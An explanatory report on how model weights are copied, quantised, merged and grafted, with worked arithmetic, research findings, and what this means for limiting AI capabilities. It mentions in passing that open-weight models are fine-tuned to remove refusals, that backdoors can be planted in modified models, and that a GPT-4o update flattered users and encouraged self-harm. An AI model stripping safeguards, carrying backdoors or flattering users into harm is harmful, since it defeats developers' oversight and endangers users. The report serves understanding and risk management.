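# Copying, merging and grafting model weights, and what it means for controlling AI capabilities

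## What model weights are and what a copy contains

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Together with the network's architecture, the fixed set of calculations that uses these numbers, they determine how the model responds to any input. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training a large language model, a network that produces text, can take trillions of words and a great deal of computing power. The trained weights are saved in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it and, with a short program, average it with another such file or move part of it into a different model. This matters to companies and governments that want to limit what AI systems can do, because a limit that holds for one set of weights may not hold for new weights made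 from it.

### Weights, architecture and tokenizer

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. For example, a layer might receive two numbers, 2 and 1, and have four weights arranged in a square, with 3 and −1 in the first row and 0.5 and 2 in the second. The first row gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5, and the second gives 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. The layer's output, (5, 3), goes through a simple function and then to the next layer. Training adjusts the four weights a little at a time to bring the network's final output closer to the desired one. The architecture fixes how many numbers this layer takes in and returns, and the weights determine the values it returns for a given input.

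Real models work the same way on a larger scale. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), has 284 billion weights in 43 layers, and each layer works on lists of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has 257 small sub-networks called "experts", though any one piece of text passes through only seven of them. An expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 2,048, or about 25 million weights. Across 257 experts and 43 layers, these matrices contain 278 billion weights, about 98 percent of the model.

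A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, and the model's first matrix has one row of weights for each. The tokenizer is a small separate file, but the weights are useless without the right one. If two models use different tokenizers, the same row stands for different tokens in each, which makes the models harder to combine.

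### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and task vectors

Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The first and longest stage, pretraining, teaches the network to predict the next token in a huge body of general text (32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. Developers do that in post-training, where they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Fine-tuning means any further training of a pretrained model, whether by its developer or by someone else who has downloaded it. Practitioners also use "base model"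 for the starting point of any fine-tune.

Fine-tuning changes the numbers and leaves the shape alone. Suppose that it turns the rows (3, −1) and (0.5, 2) of the small example into (3.2, −0.9) and (0.4, 1.95). The same input, 2 and 1, now produces (5.5, 2.75). The difference between the two sets of weights is the task vector:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Here θ₀ is all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ is all the weights after it. In the example, τ has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.05). Some researchers call a task vector a diff vector, delta or weight update. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) write all of post-training as one such difference, the post-trained weights minus the base weights. A task vector has one entry for each weight, so anyone can add it to any other model of the same shape, though the resulting model may not work.

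In the example task vector, the second row is the first row times −0.5, so multiplying a column (0.2, −0.1) by a row (1, 0.5) gives the whole square. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix and trains only a pair of thin matrices, like this column and row, whose product is the update. This saves no space for a two-by-two square, but for one of DeepSeek's expert matrices, which has 8.4 million numbers, a pair of width 16 has only 98,304, or 1.2 percent as many. A set of such pairs is an adapter, a small file that a user can load beside the model or add permanently to its weights.

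*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. It points out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and pipeline. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

### Why a copy is exact

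A model's weights are stored in an ordinary computer file, or in several files if the model is large. In Safetensors, a common format, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each matrix's name, number format, shape and the positions where its numbers begin and end, and the numbers come after the header. The *Safetensors documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, shows how to read one matrix by name, or only a slice of it, with a few lines of code. Extracting a single layer from a model is just as easy.

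A program can check a copy by comparing its checksum with the original's. A checksum is a short code that depends on every bit of a file. If two files have the same checksum under a standard method such as SHA-256, they are for all practical purposes identical. A copy of a copy is as good as the original and computes the same function when run with the same code and settings.

A chatbot often answers the same question differently, mostly because the software deliberately picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model computes. A smaller part of the variation comes from rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation in online services to the number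 of requests that a server handles together, which changes the order of additions. A different processor or software version can change it too. The tiny differences that result may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks, and the text that follows then differs as well.

The same effects appear when the owner of the original file moves it to another machine, so copying does not cause them. On one processor, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and got the same bits every time. Engineers can also suppress the differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) presents a system that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 to make the results more stable. DeepSeek wrote its own software so that a token's result stays identical whatever else the server is processing.

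### File size and quantisation

At two bytes per weight, a common precision, 284 billion weights take up 568 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, running at full speed, transfers the file in about 7.6 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 12.6 hours. DeepSeek's larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 3.2 terabytes and would take about 43 minutes to transfer over the faster connection.

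Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding each weight to fewer bits. Two bytes can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so the usual formats store a scale factor for each small block of weights to fit the 16 values to the block's range. With the expert weights at four bits and everything else at two bytes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up roughly 151 gigabytes, not counting the scale factors, and can be transferred in about two minutes.

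The loss in quality can be very small. NVIDIA (2026) published its own four-bit version of the model and compared it with the release on four benchmarks. The score fell from 0.658 to 0.655 on a test of recall from long documents and stayed at 0.481 on scientific coding. The largest change was a gain of 0.007 on instruction-following. However, DeepSeek had already trained the expert weights to tolerate four-bit rounding, and a model without this training may lose more. A quantised model is not an exact copy, since its checksum differs and nobody can recover the original numbers from the rounded ones. These differences hardly matter to someone who wants to use the model or to keep others from using it.

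### What a copy includes and what it lacks

A copy contains everything the model can do on its own. Abilities are not stored in separate files, so nobody can download a model's programming skill without its knowledge of virology. The copy also includes the effects of safety training, because the tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights too, but whoever holds the copy can alter it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

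A copy also contains the original model's faults, including those that nobody has found. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified many times by many people, any of whom could plant something harmful. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular base model affects every application built on it, and remains in each one unless its developers choose to install a correction.

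The things missing from a copy are mostly those the developer used to make the model or has built around it. The copy doesn't include the training data, so the recipient can neither repeat the training nor check what went into it. It also lacks the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. This state includes running averages of earlier adjustments and often a more precise version of the weights. DeepSeek keeps a 32-bit version, which for the smaller model would fill 1.1 terabytes by itself. Without the optimiser state, nobody can resume the original training run exactly where it stopped. Fine-tuning doesn't need it, because a new optimiser can start from the weights alone, so its absence does little to restrain anyone.

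The know-how behind the model is harder to obtain than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques which improve AI systems generally cannot be isolated "as a single digital artifact", as weights can. They are spread across source code, documents, experiments and the knowledge of staff. A person with a copy of the weights can use and modify the model without knowing how to train the next one.

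A copy of the weights also lacks the controls that a developer runs on its own servers. Companies that offer a model online often use filters to catch harmful requests and answers, and they can watch for abuse and suspend accounts. Developers can publish filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the copy can switch them off. Developers also cannot recall weights once they have released them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

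The remaining obstacle is hardware. NVIDIA's instructions for running its four-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash call for eight B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre equipment. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The cost of hardware is a real barrier, but it falls as processors improve and as other developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

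### Copying, merging, grafting and distillation

Four operations can pass abilities from one model to another, and they differ in what a person must have to carry them out.

| Operation | What it needs | Further training | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One model's weights | None | An identical model |
| Merging | The weights of two or more models of the same shape, in practice with shared ancestry | Usually none | One model of that shape, with a blend of abilities |
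| Grafting | A layer, adapter or task vector from a donor, and the weights of a host that it fits | Often none once the part exists | The host with something of the donor added |
| Distillation | A teacher model's outputs, and a student model to train | A training run | A different set of weights that imitates the teacher |

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. The average of the rows (3, −1) and (3.2, −0.9) is (3.1, −0.95), and a program can do the same for every weight in the two models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish merging from ensembling, which keeps the models separate, runs all of them on each question and combines their answers. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to run as one model, whereas a merged model takes no more than any of its sources. They name descent from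 the same pretrained weights as the most important condition for a successful merge.

In grafting, one model stays in charge of the shape and receives a part from elsewhere. Nutter and colleagues use the word for a particular case: they train an adapter on the base model and then add the resulting update, Δ, to the post-trained model. Their reasoning takes one line:

θ₁ + Δ = θ₀ + Δ + (θ₁ − θ₀)

The left side is the grafted model. The right side is a base model that first receives the new training and then the old post-training, reused as a fixed addition. The two sides are equal by simple algebra. Grafting is still an approximation, because actually post-training the altered base model would have changed its weights somewhat differently. It saves a lot of work because nobody has to repeat the post-training, and it worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights.

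Unlike copying, merging or grafting, distillation needs no access to the original model's weights. A student model learns from examples of a teacher model's output, and it need not share the teacher's architecture or ancestry. Imitators can therefore copy abilities from a company that keeps its weights secret, although the examples and the student's own training limit what it can learn. Developers also distil their own models. DeepSeek combined more than ten specialist teachers into one student, and reports that this largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights. At every step, its student could learn from the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Imitators usually lack this advantage and may see only the words the teacher wrote.

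## When the weights of two models can be combined

Averaging the weights of two models works only if each weight has a similar role in both. Separately trained networks rarely meet this condition, even when they share an architecture and training data and perform equally well. Training starts from random weights, so it is largely chance which hidden unit learns to detect which pattern. The unit that responds to French words may be the seventh in one network and the four-hundredth in another. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually meet the condition, because fine-tuning leaves most units' roles unchanged.

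### An example with two hidden units

A hidden unit uses its incoming weights to compute one number of a layer's output, which the next layer multiplies by the unit's outgoing weights. Relu, a common choice for the simple function in between, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. A network with one input, x, and two such units can compute

y = relu(x) − relu(−x)

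The network always returns its input. If x is 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so y is 3. If x is −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so y is −3.

Swapping the two units, together with their weights, only changes the order of the sum, so the output is still x. In the file, however, every number now has the opposite sign:

| | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing |
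|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network returns 0 for every input, even though the two original networks compute exactly the same function without error. This happens because averaging combines each unit in one network with the wrong unit in the other.

### Permutation and rescaling symmetries

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Reordering the units of a layer is a permutation symmetry. If W₁ holds the layer's incoming weights and W₂ its outgoing weights, the replacement is

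W₁ → PW₁ and W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

where P is a matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ reverses the reordering. A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and a network with L such layers has (n!)ᴸ. For three layers of 512 units this comes to about 10³⁴⁹⁸, by the count of Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*. They put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸².

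Rescaling a relu unit by doubling its incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the network's output unchanged, because 0.5 × relu(2x) equals relu(x). Averaging the two-unit network with a copy rescaled this way gives incoming weights of ±1.5 and outgoing weights of ±0.75, so the averaged network returns 1.125x instead of x. With a factor of 10 instead of 2, it returns 3.025x.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of this kind with attention layers. Attention lets a model use information from other tokens in the text. Each attention layer has several heads that work side by side, and it adds up their results, so the order of the heads is arbitrary. A head has four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how strongly each token draws on each other token, and the value and output matrices, V and O, determine what information passes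 between them. Only the products QKᵀ and VOᵀ affect the result. Anyone can therefore multiply Q by Uᵀ and K by U⁻¹, for any invertible matrix U, and the two changes cancel:

(QUᵀ)(KU⁻¹)ᵀ = QUᵀ(Uᵀ)⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

The same holds for V and O. Since the entries of U can vary continuously, every head has infinitely many equivalent versions. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that rotary position encoding, a popular way to represent word order, removes much of this freedom. The encoding inserts a rotation between Q and Kᵀ that depends on the distance between two tokens. The change then cancels only if U just rotates and scales the same pairs of coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the free numbers in U from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding does not restrict the changes that can be made to V and O.

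Transformers have one more large symmetry. A list of numbers for each token runs through the whole model, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that this list, treated as a vector, can be rotated without changing the model's output if every matrix that reads or writes it is adjusted to match. This works directly in models that use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, and in others after some rewriting.

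### The loss barrier

To find out whether two models can be averaged, researchers measure the performance of the mixtures between them. They use the loss, L, a number that is higher the worse a model's predictions are. A mixture with a share t of model B and the rest of model A has the weights (1 − t)A + tB, and t = 0.5 gives the plain average. The loss barrier is the maximum, over all t from 0 to 1, of

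L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)]

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a steady rate from A to B. The barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds this value along the way.

In the two-unit example, the mixture a fraction t of the way from the original network to the swapped one returns (1 − 2t)²x. Suppose the loss is the squared error for the input 1. Both parents have a loss of 0. A quarter of the way between them, the output is 0.25 and the loss is 0.5625. Halfway, the output is 0 and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1.

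Two models with a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity. Definitions of the barrier vary slightly. Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the plain average of the parents' losses, while Song and Zheng subtract the higher of the two. The choice hardly matters when the parents perform about equally well. Under any of these definitions, the average of two connected models can still be worse than the better parent.

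Song and Zheng also give a mathematical reason why it helps if two models are close together. The loss of the average exceeds the mean loss of its parents by at most

(K/8) × ‖A − B‖²

where ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and K measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance lowers this limit to a quarter. However, K is hard to determine for a large model, and distant models may do much better than the limit, so the formula explains the general pattern without predicting particular merges.

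### How much training two models must share

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reported the founding experiment on linear mode connectivity in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies and finished training each copy separately on the same images, but with different random orders and random alterations. They then measured the error rate of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two finished networks' weights. They counted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier, and repeated the test with three random starting points and three training runs from each.

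Sharing the same random starting weights was not enough. With k = 0, the error rate between the copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a very small one that reads handwritten digits. This happened even to ResNet-20, which classifies 91.7 percent of test images correctly when left alone. A fairly short period of shared training removed the barrier:

| Network | Image collection | Shared training needed |
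|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 1.5 percent |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3 percent |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger images, 1,000 classes) | 16 percent |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 percent |

The shared early training made the difference, not the shorter time that later copies had to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving the copies a full-length training run regardless of k, and the barriers did not change.

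Other researchers had already found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. Such paths don't help with merging, because the average of two models lies on the straight line between them.

In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models with the GPT-2 architecture. They trained one model for 85 percent of the planned steps, made 100 copies, and trained the copies for the remaining 15 percent on various mixtures of web pages, books, mathematics, code and French. They did this at three model sizes (51, 124 and 355 million weights) and tested 40 pairs at each size. None of the 120 pairs had a barrier.

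The average did not always beat both parents, though. It did in 59 of 60 cases when the parents had trained on the same mixture. When the mixtures differed, it did in 18 of 20 cases at the smallest size, 15 of 20 at the middle size and only 5 of 20 at the largest. A barrier test can therefore show that two models are compatible even when merging them isn't worthwhile. It's unclear whether the decline continues in larger models, since all three sizes are tiny by current standards.

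### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights with their assistant versions. Post-training had changed almost every matrix, but only slightly. The change ranged from 0.6 percent of the size of the original weights in Mistral-7B to 15.6 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The cosine similarity between the base and assistant weights averaged more than 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and unrelated lists score about 0. For four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama families, Wang also measured the loss at points between the base and assistant weights, and found no barrier.

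Models with the same architecture don't necessarily have this similarity. As a control, Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layer's output stayed the same apart from rounding, but the similarity of its weights to those of the assistant version fell from about 1 to 0.002, so post-training had evidently kept the units in their original order.

More extensive training can undo this compatibility. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from Qwen2.5 base models, but their developers continued pretraining them on large amounts of code or mathematics. Their cosine similarity to the base ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and their weights had changed by at least 30 percent. For the versions with 1.5 billion weights, Wang reports that the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the path between their weights and the base model's. Each rise of one nat divides the probability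 the model gives the correct token by about 2.7, on average.

These figures probably overstate the barrier. Wang mixed the main blocks of the two models but appears to have kept the specialised model's input and output matrices throughout. In that case, the endpoint meant to be the base model is a hybrid of the two, which would explain why its loss is so high even though the base model predicts ordinary text well. The low cosine similarities don't depend on this choice.

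Nobody has found a safe distance that applies to all models. In a trial by Biggs and colleagues, the smallest models moved about 16.5 percent from the shared checkpoint, and models trained in the same way had no barriers. Llama-3.2-1B moved slightly less, yet Wang measured a rise of about 2.7 nats, nearly all due to the last block. The same doubt about mismatched output matrices applies to this result. Ainsworth and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned from the same starting point were not linearly connected.

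### Realigning separately trained networks

If separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering one of them should make averaging possible. *Git Re-Basin* tests this idea. Its method looks for the reordering π of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A:

minimise ‖A − π(B)‖²

In the two-unit example, a program can score each pair of units by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding the results. The original's first unit, with weights 1 and 1, scores −2 with the swapped network's first unit and +2 with its second. The program therefore matches the original's first unit with the swapped network's second. This reverses the swap, and the average then works perfectly.

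For a single layer, this is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs, which computers solve quickly. For a whole network it is much harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known method solves every case both exactly and quickly. Their program finds an approximate answer by improving one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. They also tried pairing units that respond alike to the same examples, and training the reordering itself to lower the averaged model's loss. Training gave the best results but took far more computation.

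All three methods removed the barrier between small networks that read handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, matching by weights removed it between ResNets only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, it cut the barrier by 67 percent. In another test, two networks trained on differently skewed parts of a dataset with 100 classes. Their average had a lower loss on the full dataset than either parent, but no higher accuracy. It did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a network trained on all the data.

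The benefit of width has some theoretical support. Song and Zheng summarise a proof from *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) that sufficiently wide two-layer networks are very likely to be linearly connected after reordering. However, much of the evidence concerns only two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that a reordering that aligns one network with another may not align it with a third, which makes it harder to merge many models at once.

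Even well-matched units are not identical, so averaging them can distort the signals inside the network. A later method, REPAIR, corrects the statistics of these signals after the merge. According to Song and Zheng, results with REPAIR showed that many apparent barriers came from these distortions and could be partly corrected.

### Realigning transformers

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, which have the additional symmetries of attention and rotation. Theus and colleagues took these into account. They trained pairs of six-layer transformers from different random weights and compared several ways of aligning them:

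| Alignment method | Barrier between image models (CIFAR-10) | Barrier between small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching by responses | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Trained alignment, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Trained alignment, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The zero barrier in the last row was the first for separately trained image transformers. The language models still have a barrier of 0.41, which means that a mixture of them gives the correct token roughly a third less probability than expected from the two original models. The best method also needs training data and a separate training run, though this run trains only the alignment and leaves the models' knowledge unchanged.

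Tran and colleagues tested how well alignment works as more of a model differs. They replaced parts of a trained transformer with random weights, retrained those parts several times and tried to align the resulting models. When they replaced only the first attention layer, the models were reliably connected after alignment. In six-layer models, reordering the heads alone left 41 to 96 percent of the original barrier, and aligning the matrices inside each head as well left 7 to 12 percent.

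When Tran and colleagues replaced all the attention and feed-forward layers, connectivity appeared only on small datasets. It did not appear on ImageNet or on three larger text datasets, even after they tried many head orders and random starting points. The language models in these tests had only 12 layers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes linear connectivity as often emerging once researchers account for symmetries, but these results suggest that this holds mainly for small networks and datasets.

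A failed search doesn't prove that no alignment exists. There are too many possibilities to check, nobody has described all the symmetries of a complete deep model, and no general test can certify that an alignment is the best one. Separately trained models may also differ in ways that symmetries don't account for. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the individual axes of internal representations in 12 pairs of language models, including one pair that differed only in random seed. The average alignment score was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. This small difference fits the finding by Theus and colleagues that rotation matters as well as reordering.

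*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to transfer a task vector from one model to another without matching their units. The method uses a few labelled examples to work out whether each of the second model's weights should rise or fall to improve its performance on the task, and keeps only the task vector entries with the matching sign. If the task vector has the entries 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.05, and the examples call for up, down, down and up, the method keeps 0.2 and −0.1 and sets the others to zero. To a first approximation, a small enough step in the resulting direction does not raise the loss. On image and text models, the method did better than simply adding the task vector, but not as well as proper fine-tuning.

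None of these methods has produced a barrier-free average of two separately pretrained language models of the size that companies now release.

### Conditions for compatibility

In practice, people who want to merge models check, among other things, that the models have the same shape and the same tokenizer. A program will usually report an error if the shapes differ. It won't report one if two vocabularies have the same size but different entries, and the merged model will work badly. Theus and colleagues could align image models of different widths by first expanding the smaller one, but the loss still rose near the smaller model's end of the path between the two models.

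The third condition is that both models descend from the same pretrained checkpoint. Sharing the same random starting weights is not enough. Someone who wants to add a skill by merging therefore needs a donor with the same ancestor as the host. This is a weak restriction for popular open-weight base models, which have thousands of fine-tuned descendants, but a much stronger one for a model with no public relatives. Developers can also use the symmetries to release a model that works normally but is hard to merge.

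Finally, neither model should have moved too far from the ancestor. Ordinary post-training usually keeps a model close enough, but long continued pretraining may not. Researchers have used the open model OLMo 2 to study the related question of how well updates transfer between checkpoints of the same training run. The surest way to check a particular pair is to average the two models' weights and measure the loss of the result. Anyone with the hardware to run the models can test many combinations this way and keep the ones that work.

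## How merging works and what merged models gain

Most merging methods are short formulas that a program can apply in minutes, without training. They differ mainly in how they treat a weight that several fine-tunes have changed in different ways. All of them assume that the models were fine-tuned from the same base model. In the formulas below, θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θ₁ to θₙ for the weights of the n fine-tuned models, and τ₁ to τₙ for their task vectors.

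### Averaging and task arithmetic

For n models, plain averaging gives:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Researchers call the result a model soup. To make a greedy soup, a program adds the models one at a time and keeps each only if it raises the merged model's score on a set of held-out questions.

Suppose a base model has three weights, (1.0, 0.0, −0.5). Fine-tuning it for one task gives model A, with weights (1.4, 0.1, −0.5), and fine-tuning it for another gives model B, with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The average of A and B is (1.1, 0.1, −0.1). Fine-tuning raised the third weight by 0.8 in B and left it unchanged in A, so the average raises it by only 0.4. If B's new skill depends on that weight, the merged model may have only part of the skill. The dilution gets worse with more models, because a change found in only one of n models is divided by n when they are averaged.

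Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base instead:

θ = θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + cₙτₙ

Whoever merges the models chooses the coefficients c₁ to cₙ, usually by trying several values on held-out questions. In the example, τ_A is (0.4, 0.1, 0.0) and τ_B is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.8). With both coefficients at 1, the merged weights are (1.2, 0.2, 0.3). The third weight now gets B's full change, but the second moves twice as far as it did in either model. If every coefficient is 1/n, task arithmetic gives the plain average. A negative coefficient subtracts a task vector, which is one way to try to remove an ability.

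### TIES, DARE and Model Stock

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is designed to avoid both dilution and overshooting. It first trims each task vector by setting all but its largest entries to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and uses the sign of the total to determine whether the weight should rise or fall. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign and adds the average, sometimes scaled, to the base weight.

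If TIES keeps the two largest changes of each model in the example, A's task vector stays (0.4, 0.1, 0.0) and B's becomes (−0.2, 0.0, 0.8). The two changes to the first weight have opposite signs. A's is larger, so TIES uses 0.4 and drops B's −0.2. Only one model has a change left for each of the other two weights, so TIES uses those changes at full size.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
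| Base | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Model A | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| TIES | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

TIES looks best here because it keeps the largest changes at full strength. However, it discards B's change to the first weight, and larger changes don't necessarily matter more.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", deletes a random share p of the entries in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.5, each change has an even chance of doubling or disappearing, so A's change of 0.4 becomes 0.8 or 0, which still averages 0.4. A unit in a real model adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so many of these random errors cancel. Simple addition or TIES can then combine the thinned task vectors, which overlap less than the originals.

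Model Stock averages the models and then moves the result part of the way back towards the base:

θ = t × θ_average + (1 − t) × θ₀, where t = n cos φ / (1 + (n − 1) cos φ)

Here φ is the typical angle between the task vectors. If they all point the same way, cos φ and t are both 1 and the result is the plain average. If they are at right angles, cos φ and t are both 0 and the result is the base model. For two models with a cosine of 0.5, t is two-thirds. The method treats what the fine-tunes have in common as signal and their differences as noise, which makes sense for several models trained on the same task. It doesn't suit A and B, because their cosine is about −0.2, which makes t negative, so the formula moves the base away from their average.

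### Merging a random selection of public fine-tunes

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) is the largest test of these methods on ordinary public models. It uses twelve downloaded fine-tunes of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). The fine-tunes were deliberately varied, and those of Llama 3.2 3B included models for mathematics, coding, safety and home automation, one that evaluates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*, and one whose maker had removed its refusals.

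For each base model and method, Hitit and colleagues merged 15 random selections of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes, and then all twelve. They measured each merged model's accuracy on sixteen benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and common sense.

Besides task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock, they tested three newer methods that split each layer's changes into independent directions and rank them by strength. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each fine-tune and adjusts them so that they don't overlap. Iso-C gives every direction of the combined update the same strength. Subspace Boosting raises the weaker directions to a minimum strength, and works as an addition to task arithmetic or TIES. The table shows the average change from the base model, in percentage points:

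| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models | Merges of 6 that beat the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 | 100% |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 | 63% |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | 87% |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 | 97% |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 | 82% |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 | 8% |
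| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 | 12% |

Only task arithmetic produced reliable gains, and they were small. With all twelve fine-tunes, it improved three of the four models by 0.74 to 0.89 points and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.56. The largest gain on any single benchmark was about 13 percent, on a test of physical reasoning. The Iso-C merge of all twelve Llama 3B models produced it, but that merge lowered the average over all benchmarks by 2.5 points.

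The winning method was in fact plain averaging. Hitit and colleagues set every coefficient to 1, but the software they used, MergeKit, divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models unless the user turns this off. They found that the task vectors were almost at right angles to one another. The average of twelve such vectors of equal length is only 29 percent as long as each one, so the merged model stays close to the base and can't lose much. Without the division, their sum is about 3.5 times as long as each one. When Hitit and colleagues turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as they scaled up the update.

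The right angles also explain why Model Stock hardly changed the base model, since they make its formula give a t close to 0. The settings chosen for TIES limited its effect. Accuracy fell whenever its update grew, so the researchers kept only the largest 10 percent of changes and added them at a tenth of their strength.

Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more fine-tunes scored higher than the base model, even though only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes did and the fine-tunes averaged 1.1 points below it. Merging therefore did more than dilute the bad fine-tunes. The fine-tunes evidently shared some useful changes, which averaging preserved better than the harmful ones.

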